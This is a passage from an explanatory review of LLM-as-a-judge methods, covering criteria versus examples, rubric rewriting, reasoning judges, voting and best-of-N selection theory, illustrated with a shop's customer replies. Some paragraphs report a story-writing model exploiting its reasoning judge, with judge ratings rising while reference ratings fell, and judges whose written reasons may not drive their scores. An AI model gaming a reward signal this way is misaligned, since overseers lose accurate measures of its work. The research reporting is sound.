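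Both examples can also mislead the judge. Suppose the next customer has returned a kettle and wants the money back. A reply that promises to post a new kettle tomorrow closely resembles example A, so a judge that scores by resemblance will prefer it to a reply that offers a prompt refund. Example B is the longer of the two, so the judge may penalize length and give a low score to a reply that needs three sentences to explain how to return a parcel. The owner could make it clearer which difference matters by using two versions of one reply that differ only in the number of apologetic sentences, though none of the experiments below tests such pairs.

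### One sentence compared with one example

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (April 2026) compared adding a criterion with adding an example. They used 1,753 questions from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode off, though it was still prompted to give a short explanation. It scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. A question counted as correct only if the correct answer scored higher than the other three, so a tie for the top score was an error.

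Each of five categories had its own one-sentence criterion. For mathematics, the judge was told to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. The example was another question, usually from the same category, with one of its answers and that answer's score. The researchers tried each addition with one evaluation per answer and with the average of eight evaluations. Accuracy is in percent, and cost is relative to one evaluation with the plain prompt.

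| Added to the prompt | Accuracy, one evaluation | Accuracy, eight evaluations | Cost, eight evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 81.5 | 5.0 |
| Criterion | 74.7 | 83.6 | 5.3 |
| Example of a bad answer | 73.8 | 81.7 | 5.6 |
| Example of a good answer | 72.4 | 81.0 | not given |
| One example of each | 72.8 | 81.5 | not given |
| Example from another category | 72.4 | 81.7 | not given |
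| Criterion and bad example | not given | 82.6 | 6.8 |

With one evaluation, the criterion added 3.0 points and raised the cost by about a tenth. The examples added between 0.7 and 2.1 points. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. With eight evaluations, the criterion still added 2.1 points, but the examples made almost no difference.

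Combining the criterion with the example did not help: it scored one point below the criterion alone, which is within the margin of error. With the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, adding the example to the criterion lowered accuracy from 81.5 to 79.2 percent, the same as the plain prompt. The cost of 6.8 overstates the cost of the combination because it also includes running the smaller model.

Lail and Markham suggest that an example helps the judge use the scale more consistently, and that averaging eight evaluations already has the same effect. Their design makes this likely, because the score in the example came from GPT-5.4 itself, so the example showed the judge how it had scored another answer and contained no human opinion. An example from an unrelated category helped as much as a good answer from the same category, as one would expect if the example only made scoring more consistent.

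The shop owner's example A, by contrast, corrects the judge, which would probably have given that reply an 8 instead of the owner's 10. The RewardBench 2 experiment shows that a judge gains little from seeing its own scores, but it doesn't show how much a judge gains from a correction.

### Examples with human scores

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) comes closer to testing that. For each possible label, it added to the prompt one example on which human raters had agreed. In most cases this barely raised the judges' agreement with people. The clearest exception was the fluency of summaries in SummEval, where Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the raters rose from 4.5 to 35.6 percent.

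Fluency in SummEval has five levels, so random guessing would match the raters about 20 percent of the time. A judge that matched them only 4.5 percent of the time was evidently using a different part of the scale, and the examples corrected much of this. The correction is useful for reporting average scores but matters less in best-of-$N$ selection, which depends only on the order of the candidates.

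*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared prompts on ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated the sentiment and toxicity of short sentences, which 10 to 15 people had also rated from 1 to 7. One prompt gave only the task and the scale. Another added fuller instructions and three examples. The longest also described each score level and gave a reasoning procedure and more examples.

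The judges' toxicity scores differed from the human ratings by an average of 0.21 points with the bare prompt and 0.12 with the longest. For sentiment, a less subjective task on which people agreed more, the choice of prompt made almost no difference. The examples always came with longer instructions, so the improvement on toxicity can't be attributed to the examples.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose sentences that raters agreed on and whose average rating was close to a point on the scale. No sentence averaged exactly 7, so they accepted an average of 6.7 or higher for the maximum. Clear cases like these show where the ends of the scale are but give little guidance on the borderline cases the shop owner wants help with.

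### How many examples, and which ones

*Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with up to 512 examples, which took about 200,000 characters. GPT-4o rated answers to 200 school mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of its ratings changed when the researchers repeated the evaluation. The ratings became more consistent as the researchers added examples with written evaluations, but adding problems and answers without evaluations had almost no effect.

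Consistent ratings can still be wrong, and the study offers little evidence about accuracy. GPT-4o wrote the evaluations in the examples and also judged whether the resulting evaluations were better than those produced without examples. The researchers could have checked whether correct solutions to the school mathematics problems received higher scores, since the answers are known, but they compared only the evaluations.

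A single example may be too few. *MM-OPERA* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended associations between images, gave its judge several examples because its developers believed that a judge with only one tends to repeat the same scores. Repeated scores would produce ties in best-of-$N$ selection.

*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of seven methods for choosing examples in a related task, deciding whether a document is relevant to a search query. The comparison used one small open model, and its results favoured many examples from the same query. For the shop, the equivalent would be scored replies to the same complaint. An owner with sixteen candidates could score three by hand and let the judge score the rest, but this saves little work with only four candidates.

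*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) aims for variety in its examples instead. Its judge rates stories on several qualities from 1 to 5. The researchers set aside a fifth of 97 stories that people had already rated, grouped these by their pattern of scores, and took representative examples from the groups. Unlike a story with top marks throughout, a story that scores high on one quality and low on another shows the judge that the two scores can differ.

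Examples are harder to provide for judges that reason in writing, because a complete example needs an evaluation as well as a score. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) describes this problem in research assessment, where a model writes several paragraphs about an article and ends with a score. Expert reports on the same article always differ, so no single report is the correct one to show. An example with only a score avoids this choice but omits the reasoning the model is supposed to write.

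The order of the examples may matter too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) cites 2022 research in which order alone changed classification accuracy by up to 30 points, but its own experiment on judges kept the order fixed. Song and colleagues say that results depend on the choice and order of examples, but they drew new examples for almost every question and did not vary the order by itself.

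None of these studies measured whether a judge copies surface features from its examples, as in the case of the customer who wanted a refund. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues at Nvidia, who had a language model extract principles from human feedback and found that examples in the prompt skewed the principles it produced. Extraction offers more room for imitation than scoring does because the model is free to choose its words. The result is therefore a reason to test judges for copying, but it doesn't prove that they copy.

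### The balance of good and bad examples

Ahmad and colleagues did test the mix of positive and negative verdicts in a set of examples. Their judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, was given only text and decided whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. The researchers gave it four examples at a time, of which one, two or three were acceptances, and used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout. Two people labelled every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

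On the first dataset, NExT-QA, human labelers accepted 56.5 percent of the answers. The table shows the judge's results with each set of examples. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the published error counts.

| Examples | Answers accepted | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 73% | 38% | 63 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (first set) | 55.5% | 63% | 46% | 82 |
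| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (second set) | 55.0% | 68% | 38% | 69 |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 94% | 76% | 73 |

With three acceptances among the examples, the judge accepted 86 percent of the answers, nearly 30 percentage points above the rate in the human labels. With three rejections, its acceptance rate barely changed. The pattern was the same on the second dataset, MSVD-QA. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased toward acceptance, so positive examples increase the bias while negative ones must first offset it. They did not measure the probabilities that would confirm this. They also tested each kind of imbalance with only one set of examples, and the set with three acceptances had a different mix of question types from the others.

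A lenient judge is a particular problem in best-of-$N$ selection when the verdict is only yes or no. If the judge accepts 86 percent of candidates independently, it accepts all four candidates

$$0.86^4 \approx 0.55,$$

or 55 percent of the time, which leaves a four-way tie. At an acceptance rate of 55.5 percent, this happens about 9 percent of the time. The researchers did not test graded scores, where a judge could become more lenient without producing so many ties.

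Balancing the verdicts evidently did not make a set of examples good, though the acceptance rates alone do not show this. The first balanced set led to 82 errors, the most of any set, including the one with three acceptances. It also led to the most errors on MSVD-QA, 74, compared with 59 to 65 for the other three sets. Some of this may be chance, since there were only 200 answers. Even with the best set, the judge agreed with people far less often than the two human labellers agreed with each other. A newer and larger judge might respond less strongly to its examples.

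The study also reports that scores varied by up to 18 points depending on which single example the researchers drew. That figure comes from a part of the experiment where both the judge and the model writing the answers received the examples, so it reflects changes in both the answers and the judging.

### Using labelled cases to rewrite the criteria

A user can look for the rule behind labelled cases and add it to the criteria instead of showing the cases to the judge. The judge then doesn't have to infer the rule, and the user can read and correct it.

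*Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoCalibrate, a method that automatically writes a judge's criteria from scored examples. GPT-4 reads a few texts with expert scores and drafts criteria that would explain those scores. A program repeats this with many samples, tests each draft on the labelled set, and keeps the drafts that produce scores correlating best with the experts'. GPT-4 then revises these drafts using cases where the resulting scores differed strongly from the experts'. The best-performing criteria are added to the judge's prompt without the examples.

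In one case, GPT-4 revised criteria for the fluency of news summaries after seeing its errors. It added that a summary should use the correct format and not, for instance, be a list of bullet points. The correlation with expert scores rose from 0.62 to 0.64. The experts had apparently applied a convention that the earlier criteria left out.

Across six datasets, AutoCalibrate's scores matched human judgments more closely than those of GPT-4 without criteria. On the news summaries, the average correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.64. On QAGS-CNN, a test of whether summaries invent facts, selecting criteria against human labels raised it from 0.65 to 0.72, and revising those criteria raised it to 0.74. The number of examples used to draft the criteria made a significant difference only on QAGS-CNN, and 8 to 12 were enough on every task. These results don't show how many examples a judge needs in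 its scoring prompt.

Netflix has built a system of this kind for the short messages that explain why it recommends a film or series. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe three judges, one for each requirement that a message must meet. People labelled about 900 messages, some of them deliberately borderline, as pass or fail and wrote a reason for every fail.

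To improve a rubric, the system first runs the judge on the labelled messages. For each message that both the judge and a person rejected, a second model checks whether they gave the same reason. A third model then rewrites the rubric, using the wrong verdicts and the right verdicts with wrong reasons. The reasons matter in this system because a rejected message goes back to the model that wrote it with the judge's explanation, and a wrong explanation would lead to a useless revision.

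Kong and colleagues compared this method with one that used only wrong verdicts, without reasons, over eight random splits of the data. On the first requirement, adding the reasons helped the judge catch more bad messages, though it also rejected more good ones. On the second, the original rubric left little room for improvement, and the methods did equally well. On the third, every rewrite based on verdicts alone made the judge worse at catching bad messages, so the procedure kept essentially the original rubric, while the method with reasons improved the rubric. Writing a short explanation beside each label therefore seems worth the effort, at least where the original rubric is weak.

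During its online tests, Netflix also had people label about 300 new messages each week, with at least three raters per message. The majority verdict served as the reference for both the judge and the individual raters. On each measure $M$, such as the share of bad messages caught, the judge had to satisfy

$$M(\text{judge}) \geq \text{mean}(M(\text{raters})) - 2\,\text{sd}(M(\text{raters})),$$

where sd is the standard deviation. If three raters scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the mean would be 0.90, the standard deviation 0.05 and the threshold 0.80. If they scored 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the threshold would fall to 0.60. The rule makes allowance for difficult weeks, but it also lets a poor judge pass when the raters disagree a great deal.

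A judge that falls below the threshold triggers a new round of rubric rewriting, and a person must approve the result. The judges stayed above the threshold in every week of the five-week test, so the automatic trigger remains untested in live use. Members who saw the explanations watched 0.2 percent more unfamiliar titles than members who saw none. That comparison shows a small benefit from the explanations but doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting the rubrics.

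The weekly reviews found problems that the agreement measures missed. Some messages satisfied a requirement with a single vague adjective such as "exciting", according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of Netflix's 14 October 2026 technology blog post about the system. When a pattern like this recurred, Netflix's writing experts changed the human raters' guidelines, which are also the starting point for the judges' rubrics.

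Neither AutoCalibrate nor the Netflix study compares a rewritten rubric with a prompt that contains the same labelled cases as examples. Kong and colleagues mention retrieving examples for each message only as future work. The shop illustrates a possible advantage of a rule. The owner's revised criterion, that a reply need not state when a parcel will arrive, corrects the same mistake as example A without giving the judge a reason to favour replies that promise to post something.

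### Models trained as reasoning reward models

None of these experiments tested scored examples with a model trained as a reasoning reward model. The judges were general-purpose language models. Those that Vaugrante and Hagendorff used could reason but had no special training in scoring. Kong and colleagues suggest turning their judge into a reasoning reward model but have not done so.

The results may not carry over to trained reward models, because these are trained on a particular kind of input. RewardAnything was not trained with scored examples, and adding them would leave less room for the candidates in its short inputs. The closest precedent is Prometheus, whose developers trained it with a reference answer that would deserve a 5. But that answer responds to the same prompt as the candidate, unlike the shop owner's examples, which respond to other customers.

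The owner can test a reward model with and without the examples on old complaints for which the best reply is known. A small trial will reveal only large effects. With 20 complaints, one changed choice moves accuracy by five percentage points, more than the gain from the added criterion on RewardBench 2.

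## Experiments on reasoning and repeated sampling

Besides changing the criteria and examples a judge reads, a user can change how much it writes before scoring and how many times it evaluates the same answers. Longer reasoning and repeated evaluations both require more computation. Nvidia's reasoning model is over a hundred times slower than its scalar one, and eight evaluations contain about eight times as much text as one.

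### Turning the reasoning off

Yu and colleagues had the trained RewardAnything skip its reasoning and go straight to the scores and ranking. Its accuracy on RABench, their benchmark of unfamiliar principles, fell from 81.9 to 73.9 percent. The loss was about twice as large in mathematics as elsewhere:

| Domain | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.6 | 74.8 | 6.8 |
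| Code | 81.9 | 74.1 | 7.8 |
| Safety | 84.4 | 77.4 | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | 79.6 | 65.3 | 14.3 |

RewardAnything clearly depends on its reasoning, but other judges may not. Its training partly rewarded reasoning before scoring, so the experiment without reasoning tested it in a way it had never been trained for. A copy trained from the start to give scores directly might do better than 73.9 percent, but the published experiments don't show whether it would.

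Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-GRM scored 2.4 points lower overall without its principle-writing step. The drop was 4.0 points on RewardBench and less than 2 on each of the other three benchmarks. The result is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the model still wrote a critique of the answers before scoring them.

A fairer comparison uses the same model with and without reasoning, after training it to do both. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, did this with three small Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model compared pairs of answers from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2 in both modes. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, but on safety and knowledge it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

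Reasoning can improve a choice only when the judge would choose differently without it. Zhang and colleagues found less room for improvement in larger models, which already judged better than smaller ones without reasoning. In the individual cases they read, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something step by step, made no difference when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

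Two earlier studies are more favourable to reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that reasoning raised the average score on a multilingual version of RewardBench from 75.6 to 84.5 percent, and that better prompts for judges without reasoning did not close the gap. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent when they gave a verdict without first writing an explanation. On hard comparisons, though, the effect depended on the judge. The weaker Qwen3-30B became 52 percent worse, while a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly.

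### Much longer reasoning

Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, an early-2025 model that reasons at great length, on 300 items from RewardBench, where it scored 84.9 percent. On the full benchmark, a smaller DeepSeek model with 236 billion parameters, tuned to write principles and critiques, scored 85.3 percent, and the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scored 86.0 percent. The researchers concluded that long reasoning does not significantly improve a generalist reward model.

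The overall scores don't support much of a conclusion, because the difference between the models is far smaller than the margin of error, which is about four points either way with 300 items. The models were also trained for different tasks, R1 for solving problems and the other two for judging.

R1 scored higher than DeepSeek-GRM on reasoning tasks (95.6 percent against 83.8) but lower on safety (73.3 percent against 88.0). During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM's evaluations lengthened most on reasoning tasks, hardly changed on ordinary chat, and became slightly shorter on safety.

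### Reasoning judges as trainers

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the largest comparison of reasoning and answer-only judges. The judges were used to train models to write short stories, a task with no checkable right answer.

To measure quality across thousands of new stories, they trained Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had received more votes. This "Gold" evaluator predicted correctly on 79 percent of pairs it had not seen. They used it to label about 22,000 more pairs, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels. Answer-only judges learned to output the verdict directly. Reasoning judges learned to write out their reasoning before the verdict, through GRPO, the reinforcement learning method also used to train DeepSeek-GRM and RewardAnything.

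Each judge then trained a writing model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The writer produced two stories for a prompt, the judge picked the better one, and an update made the writer more likely to produce stories like the winner. Every ten updates, the researchers saved sample stories, and Gold compared the stories from different stages and different runs. They turned these comparisons into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the expected chance that $A$ beats $B$ is

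$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

The reasoning judges matched Gold's labels on the fixed pairs of Reddit stories more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the writer trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating. The average gap across all eight settings was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67 percent of comparisons. In five of the eight, the gap was larger than chance variation in the comparisons would explain.

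Several things besides reasoning could have produced this result. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, and the method can have a large effect. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge matched Gold on 83.2 percent of pairs after GRPO, but on only 64.7 percent after imitating a larger model's reasoning. Gold is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share the answer-only judges' biases. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare the best stories from two settings, it chose the answer-only judges' stories in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference. No people rated the stories. In one setting, 94 percent of the sampled stories from the answer-only judge's best writer began with the same line, which most readers would count against them.

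Even if the result is right, it may not apply to someone who picks the best of several answers once, because those answers come from a model that the judge has not changed. In training, the judge's choices changed the writer throughout a full run of roughly 90,000 prompts. If the judge overrates a certain kind of ending, the writer will produce more such endings, and the judge will then reward them more often. One run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge probably went wrong in this way. Between updates 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the writer rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while Gold's rating fell from 803 to 502.

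The test on fixed pairs is closer to selection, and the reasoning judges did best on it. But the stories in those pairs were written by different people, so they probably differ more than drafts from one model would. Raychev and colleagues did not test best-of-$N$ selection.

### Criteria that benefit from reasoning

Reasoning seems to help most when the judge has to work something out, such as whether a proof is valid or a program handles an unusual input. Zhang and colleagues' comparison, R1's scores by category and RewardAnything's extra loss in mathematics all fit this pattern. The evidence that reasoning helps is much weaker for qualities a reader notices at once, such as clarity or repetition. On PrincipleBench, which mostly tests such qualities, Nvidia's scalar model beat its reasoning model, although the two also have different base models. The effect on safety judgments is less clear,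 since reasoning helped the small Qwen3 models little but RewardAnything lost 7 points without it.

This may be because RewardAnything has to apply a principle that the user supplies. A judge can often recognize a harmful answer without reasoning, but it may need to work out what "gentle refusals are better than blunt ones" implies for a particular list of replies. The other possible explanation is that RewardAnything was never trained to judge without reasoning. Training a model to judge both with and without reasoning, then testing both modes on the same unfamiliar principles, would distinguish between these explanations.

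Checking whether a reply gives a date for the next step takes a little reasoning, because the judge has to find the step and decide whether the date belongs to it. Judging whether the reply sounds friendly probably takes less. The shop owner could therefore use a reasoning model for the first criterion and a faster model for the second. Zhang and colleagues automate a similar choice with a router, a small model that decides for each comparison whether reasoning is worth the extra computation. The router is designed to maximize accuracy while keeping average computation within a set limit.

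### Voting

Instead of making one evaluation longer, a user can sample several and add up the scores. With $k$ evaluations, answer $i$ receives

$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j},$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is its score in evaluation $j$. DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles for each evaluation, and a program shuffles the answers each time so that the same one doesn't always come first.

Liu and colleagues give a real example. A user asked for a JavaScript function that lists the first terms of a number sequence. Answer 2 was correct, while answer 1 added an extra term in one line, so that it gave 11 where the correct value was 8. DeepSeek-GRM evaluated the two answers three times:

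| Evaluation | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Meta model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Sum | 20 | 27 | |

The first evaluation wrongly found a mistake in both answers and gave a tie. The other two found the mistake only in answer 1, and their scores decided the vote.

Over four benchmarks, DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy, in percent, rose with the number of evaluations:

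| Evaluations | Sum of all scores | With the meta reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | not applicable |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Without the meta model, increasing the number of evaluations from one to eight added 2.7 points, and increasing it from eight to thirty-two added only 0.4 more.

The benefit of voting also depends on which single evaluation it is compared with. Sampling needs some randomness, which lowers DeepSeek-GRM's score on a single evaluation. With the randomness off, one evaluation scored 69.9 percent, and eight votes improved on that by only 0.7 points. Turning the randomness off is therefore better for a user who can run only one evaluation with DeepSeek-GRM. This doesn't extend to every judge, because Lail and Markham found no clear effect of the randomness setting on single evaluations by GPT-5.4.

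Simple statistics explain why the gain comes early. Suppose a judge's score for an answer has a constant error $b$ and a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ that is independent from one evaluation to the next. The expected squared error of the average of $k$ evaluations is then

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Voting reduces only the second part. Eight evaluations remove seven eighths of it, which is 90 percent of what thirty-two would remove. If the judge misreads the criterion the same way every time, the mistake is part of $b$, and voting will not correct it.

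Liu and colleagues' results on code show such a limit. Without a reference answer, DeepSeek-GRM could not tell correct programs from incorrect ones on one benchmark, and repeating the evaluation did not help. Given pairs of programs, it chose the correct one 50.1 percent of the time with one evaluation and 49.9 percent with thirty-two votes, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 86.6 percent when the prompt included a correct reference answer.

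Voting appeared to help much more in Lail and Markham's experiment with GPT-5.4, where eight evaluations added almost 10 points on RewardBench 2. About 70 percent of this gain came with the first three evaluations. Lail and Markham counted ties as errors, and much of the gain came from breaking them. The share of questions with a tie for first place fell from 20.4 to 4.5 percent. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one other, breaking ties at random would have raised accuracy to about 82 percent with one evaluation and about 84 percent with eight, a gain of only 2 points. Some ties surely left out the correct answer, so the real gain with random tie-breaking is probably between 2 and 10 points. The DeepSeek team broke ties at random, which may be why its gain was smaller.

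GPT-5.4 also had its reasoning mode off. Lail and Markham point out that reasoning may itself make scores less random, in which case voting would add less to a reasoning model. In the story experiment, Raychev and colleagues saw only modest gains from a majority vote over 5 or 16 verdicts by a reasoning judge.

### Discarding poor evaluations

In a plain vote, a careless evaluation counts as much as a careful one. DeepSeek's meta reward model can filter out the careless ones by estimating whether each evaluation is correct. Liu and colleagues trained it on evaluations labelled by whether their scores had picked the answer that people preferred. By default, only the scores from the better-rated half of the evaluations are added up. In the JavaScript example, the model gave by far the lowest rating to the evaluation that mistakenly scored a tie. Keeping the other two evaluations would give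 totals of 12 and 19.

Eight evaluations with this filter scored 72.0 percent on average, a higher score than thirty-two evaluations without it. Much of the improvement on checkable tasks came from questions about whether an answer follows explicit instructions. With thirty-two evaluations, the filter raised accuracy on these questions from 61.0 to 70.4 percent, but only from 69.4 to 70.0 percent in mathematics.

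The best number of evaluations to keep depends on the task. On checkable tasks, keeping only the best of the thirty-two gave the highest accuracy, 65.2 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for a plain vote. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, keeping only the best one lowered accuracy from 69.7 to 65.2 percent, while keeping sixteen raised it to 70.3 percent. Judgments of preference seem to benefit from several evaluations, while one good evaluation may be enough to establish a fact.

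The filter could work against a user with an unusual criterion. The meta model learned from general preferences, so it may discard evaluations that apply the criterion correctly. If the shop owner wants one sentence of apology and most annotators like three, the filter could treat an evaluation that favours the shorter apology as a mistake. The researchers did not test this, so a plain vote is safer when the criterion goes against common taste.

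### Larger judges or more votes

Small models gain the most from voting. In Lail and Markham's experiment, eight evaluations added 9.8 points for GPT-5.4, 14.4 for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for GPT-5.4 nano. With eight evaluations each, GPT-5.4 mini with the one-sentence criteria matched GPT-5.4 without criteria, at 81.5 percent, for about a quarter of the cost. The best result, 85.8 percent, also came from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with criteria and eight evaluations. Even with voting, GPT-5.4 nano reached only 71.4 percent.

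Liu and colleagues report a similar trade-off between repeated sampling and model size on RewardBench, where thirty-two votes by the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scored 88.5 percent and one evaluation by a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4 percent. The larger model had completed only the first stage of training, on fewer examples, so its score understates what a judge of that size can do. The benefit of size can also level off. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter writer, the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge gave better results than any smaller answer-only judge, but the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

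Lail and Markham found that variation in a small judge's scores was a poor guide to its mistakes. They were testing whether to save money by using a larger judge only where the small one's scores varied. A randomly chosen wrong verdict showed more variation than a randomly chosen correct one only about 60 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. Replacing some of the scores with the larger model's also rarely changed which of the four answers won. Close agreement among eight evaluations is therefore not proof that they are right.

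### Whether the written evaluation explains the score

A judge that writes an evaluation before scoring doesn't necessarily base the score on it. The connection appears to be weak in CLoud, a reward model that writes a critique and then produces a number from a separate output. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt CLoud and sampled several critiques of the same answers, the text varied a lot but the number hardly changed, so voting added only 0.3 points. A user who read two of these critiques might find different reasons for nearly the same score.

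The connection can also weaken during training. Chen and colleagues, who built STEP-GRM, found that rewarding only the final verdict made verdicts more accurate but judgments on individual criteria less accurate. The model's criteria also became less similar to those that people had used, with a measure of similarity falling from 30.2 to 27.4 percent. Its judgments on each criterion became increasingly biased toward the answer it had chosen overall.

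Correcting the written judgments changed the verdicts little. STEP-GRM's full training raised accuracy on individual criteria by 11.5 points over training on verdicts alone, but raised accuracy on the overall verdict by only 1.8 points. If the model simply added up its judgments on the criteria, better judgments should have improved the verdicts more.

These results show that written reasons can be wrong when the verdict is right, but they don't directly show which reasons produced the verdict. Researchers could test this by changing one statement in a finished evaluation, for example from "gives a date" to "gives no date", and having the judge continue from there to a score. If the score stayed the same, the statement had no influence on it. None of these experiments did this. The RewardAnything experiment shows only that writing something before the score helps that model, and it could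 help even if the stated reasons are not the real ones.

A user who needs to know where a score came from can ask the judge for a separate verdict on each criterion and have a program calculate the total from those verdicts. The user can then check each verdict against the reply. If the judge writes that the refund reply gives no date, but the reply says "by Friday", the user can tell that the judge is wrong without knowing why it made the mistake.

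## What theory says about choosing by an imperfect score

When a user keeps only the highest-scored of several answers, a judge's scores help only if a good answer gets the top score. The benefit depends on how much the candidates differ in quality, how well the scores track those differences, and how many candidates there are. Basic probability theory connects these quantities and explains how adding candidates can leave the user with a worse answer.

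### Measuring a choice

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) describes several measures of a judge's choices, all of which need a reference label for the quality of every candidate.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the best candidate. Random choice among four candidates achieves 25 percent. Recovery measures how much of the possible improvement the judge achieves:

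$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\bar q_{\text{judge}} - \bar q_{\text{random}}}{\bar q_{\text{best}} - \bar q_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $\bar q_{\text{judge}}$ is the average quality of the judge's picks over all prompts, $\bar q_{\text{random}}$ is that of random picks, and $\bar q_{\text{best}}$ is that of the best candidates. A recovery of 0 matches chance, 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than chance.

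Top-1 accuracy and recovery can differ widely. If four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.89, 0.40 and 0.39, a judge that picks the second has a top-1 accuracy of zero on this prompt. But a random pick averages 0.645, so the judge gains 0.245 out of a possible 0.255, a recovery of 96 percent. Recovery is more informative for most users because it reflects how much quality a wrong choice loses.

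Within-prompt correlation helps explain why recovery is high or low. It measures how well scores track quality among answers to the same prompt. It is the correlation between candidates' scores and their qualities after subtracting each prompt's average score and average quality.

### The simplest model

Suppose that score and quality are jointly normal among the possible answers to a prompt, with correlation $r$. (Here $r$ is a number, not the reward function.) Quality has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $s_i$ is candidate $i$'s score, measured in standard deviations from the prompt's average. The expected quality of a candidate with a known score is then

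$$E[q_i \mid s_i] = \mu + r\sigma s_i.$$

The judge picks the candidate with the largest $s_i$. Since the choice depends only on the scores, the expected quality of the pick is

$$\mu + r\sigma m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent standard normal variables. It is about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. A perfect judge has $r = 1$ and gains $\sigma m_N$ over random choice, while an imperfect one gains $r\sigma m_N$. Recovery is therefore $r$, whatever the number of candidates.

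If quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and $r$ is 0.5, picking the judge's top-scoring candidate gains 5.1 points with 4 candidates, 8.8 with 16 and 11.7 with 64. Going from 4 to 16 candidates adds 3.7 points, but going from 16 to 64 adds only 2.9. Returns diminish because a new candidate matters only if it outscores all the earlier ones, and the seventeenth candidate has a 1 in 17 chance of doing so. For large $N$, $m_N$ grows very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. With four candidates, improving the judge so that $r$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 gives about the same gain as doubling the number of candidates to eight.

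The model also links recovery to the accuracy on pairs that benchmarks report. For two random answers to the same prompt, the judge prefers the better one with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

An accuracy of 60 percent corresponds to $r \approx 0.31$ and 75 percent to $r \approx 0.71$. Published benchmark scores don't convert to $r$ as directly, because benchmark pairs often come from different models or were chosen to be difficult.

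The amount of training data may limit the gain in a similar way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, also treat selection as a choice among normal variables, but their judge learns about quality only from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the expected gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2pM)},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising $pM$ from one thousand to one million lifts this ceiling only from $3.9\sigma$ to $5.4\sigma$.

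Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth by training small scalar reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Their formula fitted the results closely. The proof assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A language model that can interpret a written criterion can judge answers unlike any it has compared, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it directly.

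### Why agreement across prompts says little about a choice

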